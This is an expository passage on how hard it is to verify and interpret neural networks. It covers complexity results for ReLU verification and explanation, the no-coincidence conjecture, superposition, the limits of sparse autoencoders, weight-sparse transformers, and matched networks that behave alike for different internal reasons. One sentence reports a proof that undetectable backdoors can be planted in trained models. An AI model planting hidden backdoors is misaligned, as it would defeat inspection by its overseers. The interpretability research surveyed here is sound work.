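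Finding a proof may be much harder than checking one. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would give us a quick method for every other problem in NP. Many problems in scheduling, routing and packing are NP-complete, and decades of work have produced no quick method for any of them. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A construction that Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use for their own proofs in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* shows why this is hard. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the unit max(1 − x, 0) computes "not", and the unit max(x1 + x2 − 1, 0), which is h2 in network A, computes "and". With enough of these units, a network can compute any logical formula,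 so checking whether its output is ever 1 means checking whether any combination of inputs makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-complete problem. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations of inputs.

There may be no short proof that a network *never* exceeds its limit. The engineer faced the same asymmetry when she tested for the effect of postcodes. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs make up the class coNP. Most experts suspect that NP and coNP differ, but this too is unproved.

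NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast algorithm gives the correct answer for every ReLU network, including networks built to encode logic puzzles. Nearly all trained networks might still be easy to verify. NP-completeness also concerns how the work grows with network size, so it doesn't establish how hard any single network, such as the bank's, is to verify. For that we have to look at attempts to verify real networks.

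### Verifying trained networks

Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks took up less than 3 MB and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each network had 300 ReLU units, took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scored five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification had relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a fault at an untested input.

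Katz and colleagues' program treats the whole network as a set of equations and at first allows some ReLU units to have outputs that don't match their inputs. It then repairs these units one by one, and splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repeated repairs. Often, splitting about a tenth of the units was enough to determine all the others. Two general-purpose solvers couldn't answer any of eight simple test questions in four hours each, while the new program answered each one in at most 93 seconds.

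Katz and colleagues then checked ten more demanding properties. In just under eight hours, the program proved that 42 networks never give "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. A property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four others. In one network, it found an input where the advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. It could not determine whether another network would advise a strong turn when the aircraft were far apart in height. All these networks had the same number of units, so the running times differed because of the properties and the particular weights.

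One of their further tests resembles the engineer's postcode question. They compared two copies of a network side by side to find out whether small changes to *any* input could noticeably change the output. This doubled the number of ReLU units and removed the restriction to a small region of inputs, and they succeeded only with small networks.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, as their annual competition shows. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 tools and 30 sets, with networks ranging from 100 parameters to 138 million. The best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

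That tool first works out the range of values each unit can receive. If the inputs of network A lay between 0 and 0.4, for example, their sum would be at most 0.8, so h2 would always be off and the tool would not need to consider the case where it is on. The tool splits the problem into cases only when these ranges are too loose to give an answer.

The 94% is impressive, but it covers a selected set of problems and does not mean that people can verify 94% of the networks in use. The researchers who propose the problems also set the time limits, and the participants vote on which sets belong in the main track. Many problems concern a tiny region of inputs. One set includes camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof that a classifier gives the right label throughout such a region does not establish how it behaves on any picture outside it.

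One of the harder sets of problems comes from six image classifiers trained to make such guarantees possible. The best tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and ran out of time on 2,994. For one pair of networks, the narrower network had 658 timeouts out of 10,000 and the wider one had 1,433. For another pair, trained to withstand larger changes to the same kind of picture, the narrower network had 134 and the wider one had 132. Width matters in some cases, but it does not predict difficulty by itself.

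Verifiers can also be wrong. To catch such errors, Ladner and colleagues include 100 logical formulas encoded as ReLU networks, with answers that the organisers know in advance. Across the main track, the winning tool had one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and another tool had 94. Because of rounding, an input very close to the limit may exceed it on one computer but not on another. In such cases the weights alone do not determine the answer, so a full specification must also include the software and the order in which it performs the additions.

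### Explaining one decision

The refused loan applicant wants to know the reason, which is a different question from whether the bank's network stays within a limit. Barceló and colleagues formalized several versions of the applicant's question and studied how hard each is to answer for different kinds of model. One kind is decision diagrams, which include ordinary decision trees. They assumed that each feature of the applicant is either on or off and that the model either accepts or refuses.

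| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k features reverse it? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
| Do any k or fewer of the applicant's features guarantee it? | NP-complete | Quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many possible applicants would the model accept? | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

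The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems with one search inside another. Here, a program must search for a set of features and check, for each candidate set, whether any combination of values for the remaining features changes the decision. The class #P contains counting problems, and researchers generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than those in Σ₂ᵖ.

The smallest change is easy to find in a perceptron because each feature always changes the score by the same amount in the same direction. The program ranks the features by how strongly they support the current decision and flips the strongest k. A network in which features interact, as x1 and x2 do in network A, has no such ranking.

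These results support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than networks. They also show that some properties of supposedly transparent models are hard to derive, as we should expect if opacity depends on the property. For example, the shortest guarantee is hard to find even in a decision tree. Counting accepted applicants exactly is hard for a perceptron, although a quick method can approximate the number. Under standard assumptions, no quick method can do the same for networks.

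All the hardness results for ReLU networks hold with only a few layers, so these classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones. Using a finer classification, Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6, for networks whose weights do not have too many digits. This result depends on another unproved assumption, that certain complexity classes differ.

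They do not claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability. The measure clearly leaves something out, since a program could quickly find a reason made up of 200 features that would not help the applicant understand the decision.

### Finding the units responsible

The engineer might instead look for a circuit, a subset of the network's units that carries out some task. She may have to delete several units together to find a cause, as with the two units that each added 6 to a risk score. If the smallest set whose deletion reverses a refusal had ten units, she would have about 1.5×10^25 sets of that size to try among the bank network's 1,500 units.

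*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that this problem is NP-complete even for one known input. The same is true of finding a small circuit that reproduces the output by itself, and of finding a small set of activations that, when copied from another run, reproduces that run's output. If the small circuit has to reproduce the network's output on every input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. These problems remain hard in networks with few layers, and under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

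Some related questions are much easier:

- **Units that respond to a concept.** Given one list of inputs that show the concept and another that do not, a program can quickly find every unit that is active on all of the first list and on none of the second. But it establishes this only for the inputs on the lists.
- **Backup within a small group.** A program can test whether the output survives the deletion of any few units from a chosen group, as long as the group is small. Twenty units have only about a million subsets.
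- **A circuit with one known breaking point.** Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it reproduces the output and contains at least one unit whose removal would change it. The other units may be superfluous.

Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find for a single input because we can delete units one at a time until the output changes. The set just before the change still produces the original output, and the last unit deleted is a breaking point. If we do this with the two units that each add 6, we delete one without effect and then find that the refusal depends on the other. That is true of the reduced network but misleading about the original, where neither unit was necessary. Nobody yet knows whether there is a quick way to find a circuit of any size in which *every* unit is necessary.

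Adolfi and colleagues think this may explain why some published circuits imitate a network on the test inputs but not elsewhere. A popular automatic method removes components one by one if their removal has little effect, so it is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits than minimal ones. Their explanation is plausible, but the proofs do not establish it. Even if a trained network is an easy case, a method can fail on it for many reasons, including a poor choice of test inputs. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, although they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. The verification results are more encouraging, at least for narrower questions, because solvers often avoid most of the splits required in the worst case.

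*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain learning methods, someone can plant properties in a trained network that nobody can feasibly detect, even with full access to the weights.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were threes, for example, we would expect someone to be able to explain why. It is also very surprising that a trained network makes far fewer errors than a network with random weights. Perhaps this too must have an explanation in the network's structure, which is a reason for optimism.

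The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this intuition into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These are logical circuits, not subsets of a neural network, and every gate in them gives different outputs for different inputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output. C has the property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a quick checking program V, which receives C and an additional piece of text called an advice string, such that:

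- for *every* circuit C with property P, there is an advice string that makes V accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

With n = 10, there are 2^20 inputs ending in ten zeros, or about a million. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffling of all 30-bit strings, each of these inputs would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of none would be around 10^−445. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns the ten final zeros into ten ones, and this explanation makes it unnecessary to test the million inputs. The conjecture implies that every circuit with property P, however complicated, has some short advice that V can use in this way.

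Nobody has proved the conjecture. The calculation that makes P look surprising also relies on an unproved claim, that random reversible circuits are practically indistinguishable from random shufflings. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center considers it very likely that random circuits rarely have the property, but says that the conjecture would have to be abandoned if this turned out to be wrong. With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts doubt. The Center expects that the 99% version, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Later in 2025, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* offered a proof that an additional assumption would strengthen the conjecture, and *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* considered it for neural networks,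 where it also remained unproved.

Even if it is true, acceptance by V would be weaker than a proof that C has property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. The chance that it has property P is about 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has the property. The circuits without the property have the same visible structure and no other, so V may well accept them too.

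The explanation would not have to make sense to a person either. The Center wants explanations a computer can use, for example to estimate the risk of a rare failure, and does not assume people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety. The conjecture also guarantees only that a suitable advice string exists, so the engineer could have the complete file and the checking program V and still have no feasible way to find the string.

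## Experiments on small networks: why intermediate values do not match concepts

The hardness proofs cover worst-case networks, so they leave open what kind of network training usually produces. Experimenters have studied this with networks so small, or data so artificial, that they know in advance which concepts the intermediate values could encode.

Training changes weights only to reduce the final error, so hidden units such as h1 and h2 in network A affect the loss only through the output. If later layers can use a unit's values, the loss is no lower when that unit represents a single concept.

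Suppose a layer of the bank's network has to pass on an applicant's income a and age b in two units that have no ReLU. It could hold a in the first unit and b in the second, or a + b in the first and a − b in the second. In the second case, the next layer can recover the income as half the sum of the two units and the age as half their difference. Both versions give the same output for every applicant and so have the same loss, and nothing in training favours the one people could read. More generally, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying any invertible linear transformation to such activations and undoing it in the weights that follow gives an identical network. The residual stream of a transformer is one of their examples.

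A ReLU can destroy information mixed in this way, because it acts on each unit separately. If a − b is negative, the ReLU replaces it with zero, and the next layer can no longer recover the income or the age. Features therefore tend somewhat to line up with units in layers that have ReLUs, but Elhage and colleagues point out that even there, features often do not line up with units. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features.

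Features are surprisingly hard to define. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use the word for any interpretable property that units encode. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to require interpretability, since a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They preferred to count something as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit to it, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

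### Three features in two units

Suppose a network has to keep track of whether a sentence is a question, whether it mentions money, and whether it is in French, but has only two units (again without ReLUs) to do it with. It can give each feature a direction, which is a pair of values for the two units:

- question: (1, 0)
- money: (−0.5, 0.87)
- French: (−0.5, −0.87)

These are three arrows of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle. If several features are present, the network adds their arrows. The first unit has the value −0.5 both for a sentence about money and for a sentence in French, so nobody can tell from that value alone which of the two features is present. The second unit is 0.87 for a sentence about money, whether or not the sentence is a question.

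A later layer can still recover the features. To test for money, it takes the dot product of the activations and the money direction, multiplying the first numbers together, then the second numbers, and adding the results. For a sentence that is only about money, this gives (−0.5)(−0.5) + (0.87)(0.87), or about 1. The dot products with the question and French directions are both −0.5. A ReLU turns these into zero and leaves the money value unchanged, so the layer recovers only money, at full strength.

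| Features present | First unit | Second unit | Question, money, French after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Question | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Money | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Question, money | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Question, French | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Money, French | −1 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

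When two features are present, each comes back at half strength, because each arrow points partly away from the other. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the result is the same as when no features are present. This is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units, with some errors as a result.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others. The triangle's total squared error is 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³. The alternative is to give question and money a unit each and always guess p for French, which has an average error of p(1 − p). If each feature occurs in 5% of sentences, the triangle's error is about 0.004 and the alternative's is about 0.048, twelve times as much. If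 each occurs in half of them, the triangle's error is about 0.56 and the alternative's is 0.25. The two errors are equal when p is one third.

Duede (2023) argued in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that the available evidence did not justify believing, in general, that a network's units and weights represent individual aspects of what it models. He could be right about single units even if the network encodes those aspects, because it may encode each one as a direction spanning several units.

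### When features begin to share units

In the example above, somebody chose the directions. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements by itself. Their inputs were lists of n made-up features. Each feature was zero with a certain probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list x into a smaller number of units, h, and then restore it:

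h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction for one feature, and multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every direction. The loss was the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on some features weighted more heavily than others.

When all five features were always present, the two-unit network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network encoded four of them, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it encoded all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A network without the final ReLU never encoded more features than it had units, however sparse the features were.

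The ReLU matters because it removes negative interference. If only one feature is present, the network correctly outputs zero for any other feature whose direction has a negative dot product with the first. In the triangle, the dot products between different arrows are all negative. In a pentagon, neighbouring arrows have a positive dot product of about 0.31, so the networks learned a slightly negative bias b to suppress the false signals and somewhat longer arrows to compensate for the bias.

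Elhage and colleagues also found that, as they varied a feature's sparsity and importance, the best solution changed abruptly between ignoring the feature, having it share dimensions with other features, and giving it a dimension of its own. With 400 equally important features and 30 units, each feature's share of a dimension clustered at fractions such as 2/3 (triangles, with three features in two dimensions), 1/2 (opposite pairs) and 2/5 (pentagons). They suspected that this pattern was too elegant to be true of networks in general.

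Another of their results may explain some of the odd mixtures of features that people find in units of real networks. Features that usually occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, and those that never did, opposite ones. Whether features share a unit may therefore depend more on how rarely they occur together in the data than on how similar their meanings are.

Large networks have room for far more sharing than these small ones, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the experiments only prove that training *can* produce superposition. The experimenters made up the features, and the networks had to do little more than reproduce them, although in one experiment a network computed absolute values in superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

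### Sparse autoencoders

Anyone who knows the three directions can interpret the triangle. In a real network, nobody has a list of directions, because the earlier layers learn which features to compute. Researchers most often look for the directions by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activations.

Researchers begin by running the first network on a large amount of text and recording its activations at one layer. The autoencoder then has to rebuild each list of activations, x, from a few entries in a dictionary of directions. Its encoder computes a strength for every entry, z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), and its decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The standard objective, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, is to minimise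 the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up all the strengths, so the loss is lower when few entries are active, and λ sets the weight of this term. Some versions replace the second term with a fixed limit, such as keeping only the k strongest entries.

In the triangle, the second term of the loss favours the right dictionary. Suppose one dictionary contains the three feature directions, and another contains the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with their opposites. Both can rebuild a sentence about money perfectly, but the first uses one entry at strength 1, while the second uses two entries at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. The first dictionary therefore has the lower loss, provided that the features usually occur alone. When two occur together, as in a question about money, the first dictionary needs a total of 2, against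 1.37 for the axes.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues worked with Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google with 2,304 activations per token at the chosen layer. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries on 500 million tokens, and between 80 and 320 entries could be active at a time.

The entries come without names, and there are too many for people to label by hand. Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 of the passages that activated an entry most strongly and asked a language model to describe what they had in common. A second copy of the model received the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the entry, and had to identify which ones did. Its accuracy was the entry's interpretability score, and guessing would give 0.5. A high score means the description predicts when the entry is active, but does not show whether or how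 the first network uses that direction.

The autoencoder's objective also does not refer to what the first network does with its activations. Any dictionary that rebuilds the activations with few entries satisfies the objective, whether or not those entries are the features that later layers use. Ordinary training has the same gap.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If the network has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find roughly the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched the entries of one dictionary with those of the other as closely as possible, and counted two entries as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had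 a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 is the same direction, 0 is perpendicular).

For a layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, the dictionaries shared only 30% of their roughly 131,000 entries. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, they shared 42% of about 33,000 entries. Among nine dictionaries trained on the smaller model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Dictionaries from older autoencoders with the penalty ‖z‖₁ overlapped more than those from autoencoders with a fixed number of active entries, so some of the instability comes from the choice of method.

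Many of the unshared entries had good descriptions. One, with a score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. An engineer who had trained only the second dictionary would have had no sign that the first entry was missing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing the activations, not a complete list of the features a network really uses.

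Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report somewhat more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each entry was to reappear in an independently trained dictionary, and found that the stable entries carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable entries had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text. Even so, sets of unstable entries from different dictionaries often occupied the same small group of dimensions and differed only in how they divided it up, which suggests they were not just noise.

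Autoencoders trained with different seeds might learn different dictionaries if some features are not single directions. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle in two dimensions. To move three days ahead, a later layer could rotate the point by three sevenths of a turn. No single direction represents "day of the week", so a useful description has to include the circle and the order of the points on it. An autoencoder with room for seven entries might find the days, but one with room for four would have to divide the circle into arcs, and another seed might divide it in different places. Paulo and Belrose mention this as one reason dictionaries might differ, citing 2024 work by Joshua Engels and colleagues that suggests language models do contain such irreducibly nonlinear features.

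Seven points on a circle could be one two-dimensional feature or seven features in superposition, like the pentagon with two more arrows. To tell which, an experimenter would have to find out whether later layers use the order of the days.

### Dictionaries for random networks

Another check is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained autoencoders on the real and randomised networks and scored 100 entries from each dictionary.

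The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. They fell close to chance only in a control where each token was given a new random vector every time it appeared, so that a word had no consistent representation.

A random network can score well because it still receives real text. If a token's vector is the sum of a few meaningful directions, a layer that multiplies it by a random matrix produces the sum of a few different directions, which an autoencoder can find just as well. Before one network was trained, when its weights were still random, the dictionary for an early layer already had an easily described entry for the word "papers", and the dictionary for a later layer had one for "trainers".

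Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks that the scores did not show. In the later layers of trained networks, entries responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broader entries still had accurate descriptions. In the random networks, most entries in every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. They claim only that a high average score does not prove that the method has found something the network learned, not that the method finds nothing in trained networks.

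### Known features and simple probes

Korznikov and colleagues tested the method on artificial data whose features they already knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation vector was made from about 20 of them. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of entries for each input, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while one of the other types recovered 3 of the 3,200.

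The artificial features occurred independently, unlike those in language, so the percentages may not carry over to real networks. But the experiment shows that a mostly wrong dictionary can still produce a good reconstruction.

One experiment on real activations from Gemma-2-2B compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the dictionary stayed at or near its random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. Another test measured editing: changing the active entries was meant to make the model place Paris in Japan but leave its language as French. On this test, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

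Those figures make the comparison look more damning than it is. The closest matches generally came from a version whose directions could move up to about 37 degrees from where they started, which leaves room for considerable learning. Completely fixed directions did worse, scoring 0.57–0.62 on the editing test and explaining 58% of the variation, compared with 85% for an ordinary autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

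Someone who already knows which feature to look for may not need a dictionary. She can label some examples and fit a single direction, called a probe, that separates those with the feature from those without it. In the triangle, the average activation for the two other features is (0.25, −0.43). Subtracting this from the activation for money gives (−0.75, 1.3), which points in the money direction and is one and a half times as long. *Sanity Checks* lists *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study of probing, among the works that found that autoencoders generalise poorly across tasks.

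Korznikov and colleagues also ran their own probing test. For each concept, such as the sentiment of a review, they picked the dictionary entry that matched it best and trained a classifier on that entry alone. The classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.72 with the ordinary dictionaries and 0.69 with the restricted ones, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance.

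Like the particle physicists' experiment, probes can only look for a feature that somebody has already named. They also cannot show that the network uses what they detect, as the spare unit in network A illustrated. The main attraction of a dictionary is that it might reveal a feature nobody thought to look for, but that is the claim that remains least certain after these tests.

### Training with most weights at zero

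Autoencoders try to separate the concepts mixed together in a network after it has been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead changed the training so that concepts would be less mixed in the first place. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units or take part in many tasks at once.

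The researchers then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find each circuit, they froze as many parts of the network as they could at their average values while keeping the error low. The circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall accuracy at predicting code.

One circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, determines whether the network ends a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string has to end, an attention layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second, which sets the closing mark. The circuit does the task almost perfectly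 by itself, and deleting circuits like it badly damages the network's performance.

Even here, one number represents two mutually exclusive possibilities, one when it is positive and the other when it is negative, like the opposite pairs in the 2022 experiments. The number is still easy to interpret because the two possibilities are closely related.

A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested the complete network, it made this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. Because the error was unexpected, predicting it correctly gives more reason to trust the explanation than fitting the cases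 from which the explanation was developed.

Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The quotation circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might have found it without knowing the task. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 such connections, and parts that the description leaves out add 1,217 more. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still partly spread across units that also did other things.

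With the total number of weights held fixed, setting more of them to zero made a network easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues had been unable to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. To partly get around this, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the number representing the type of quotation mark in the sparse network and translated the change to the ordinary one, the ordinary network became much more likely to produce the other mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

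Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of a weight-sparse transformer people could understand without first choosing a task. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered. To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. For a rule to count as good, the first step had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect and the second at most 25%, and the rule could apply to no more than half of the text.

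| Network | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse network trained on short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary network trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, an ordinary network | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of the nonzero weights they sampled. Sparse networks clearly did better, but 85% of the sampled weights in the best network still failed the test. Judging an explanation by the text that suggested it can be misleading, since nearly all the apparent successes in the ordinary networks disappeared on new text. Even a successful rule describes only *when* a weight matters, not what it contributes.

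### Size and readability

The triangle bears on Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. It has two units and six weights, yet someone who examined the units one at a time could not say what either stands for. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because anyone can understand the network in a minute once they have the three directions. But the network became readable only because its description changed, while its size stayed the same.

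That description is harder to find in a larger network. An engineer could plot the activations of two units for a few hundred sentences and see them lie along three arms. No such plot is possible with 2,304 activations per token and perhaps tens of thousands of features, and the tests of sparse autoencoders show how easily a search can return a plausible but wrong set of directions.

A network can have more weights and still be easier to interpret. When Gao and colleagues made a network wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. The same number of connections was spread over more units, so each unit had fewer of them. They also consider the more pessimistic possibility that very capable networks carry out complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, neither finding better directions in activation space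 nor setting more weights to zero would make those networks readable.

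## Experiments on matched systems: the same behaviour from different internal causes

Even when a network has a simple description, its outputs may fit more than one. Network A computes exclusive or by counting the inputs that are on and subtracting two if both are. Network B does the same job in another way:

h1 = max(x1 − x2, 0)

h2 = max(x2 − x1, 0)

output = h1 + h2

In network B, h1 is 1 when only x1 is on, and h2 is 1 when only x2 is on. Neither unit counts anything or detects the pair.

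| x1, x2 | A | B | A with h2 held at 0 | B with h2 held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first four rows cover every on/off input, and the two intact networks give the same output for each, so no one could tell the networks apart from these outputs alone. Deleting h2 distinguishes them, because network A then gives the wrong output for (1, 1) and network B for (0, 1). The last row also distinguishes them, because two half-strength inputs add up to a count of one in network A but cancel out in network B.

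More tests don't necessarily help. Suppose an experimenter varies x1 from 0 to 1 while keeping x2 fixed at 0 or 1. Both networks output x1 when x2 is 0 and 1 − x1 when x2 is 1, so she could test infinitely many pairs without finding a difference. Yet the networks disagree on every pair with both inputs strictly between 0 and 1. She needs a different kind of input, but she can't tell from her results which kind.

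If the inputs can only be on or off, the two networks give the same output for every input. Their internal difference then doesn't matter to someone who just wants the four answers, but it matters to anyone who plans to alter the network or remove parts of it.

### One hundred sentences

Philosophers of language discussed this problem for human speakers in the 1980s. In 1981 Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so only a hundred sentences, such as "John is happy" and "Harry is sad". *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter on how people understand pictures, sets out two theories of what a speaker of this language knows. The first has a hundred rules, one for each sentence. The second has twenty, one for each name and each predicate, and derives the meaning of a sentence from its parts. Both theories give the same meaning for any given sentence, so a speaker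 who understands all hundred sentences fits both.

Evans thought there could still be a fact about which theory is true of the speaker, because the theories imply different causes of the speaker's understanding. On the twenty-rule theory, a single internal state helps to produce the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences about John, while on the hundred-rule theory ten separate states do. The difference shows when speakers gain or lose understanding. A speaker with twenty rules who has learned "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" can understand "Harry is happy" without having heard it. If an injury destroys that speaker's rule for "John", the speaker stops understanding all ten sentences about John at once, whereas a speaker with a hundred rules could lose just one.

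The effects of an injury can be misleading, though. In 1987 Martin Davies described a speaker whose brain stores a hundred separate rules, one for each sentence, in compartments that happen to form a ten-by-ten grid. The rules for sentences about John are in one row, the rules for sentences with "is happy" are in one column, and nutrients reach the compartments along the rows and columns. If the flow through John's row stops, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John, exactly as if there had been a single rule for the name.

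Davies therefore added a test of revision. If this speaker learns that "John is happy" means something else, their understanding of the other sentences stays the same, because each compartment has its own information. A speaker with twenty rules would have to change the rule for "John" or the rule for "is happy", which would also change their understanding of other sentences. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, asks why some equally odd arrangement could not mimic the right pattern of revision as well. This is a fair worry, and it applies to networks, where two units may fail together because they jointly encode one thing or merely because both need a constant signal from a third.

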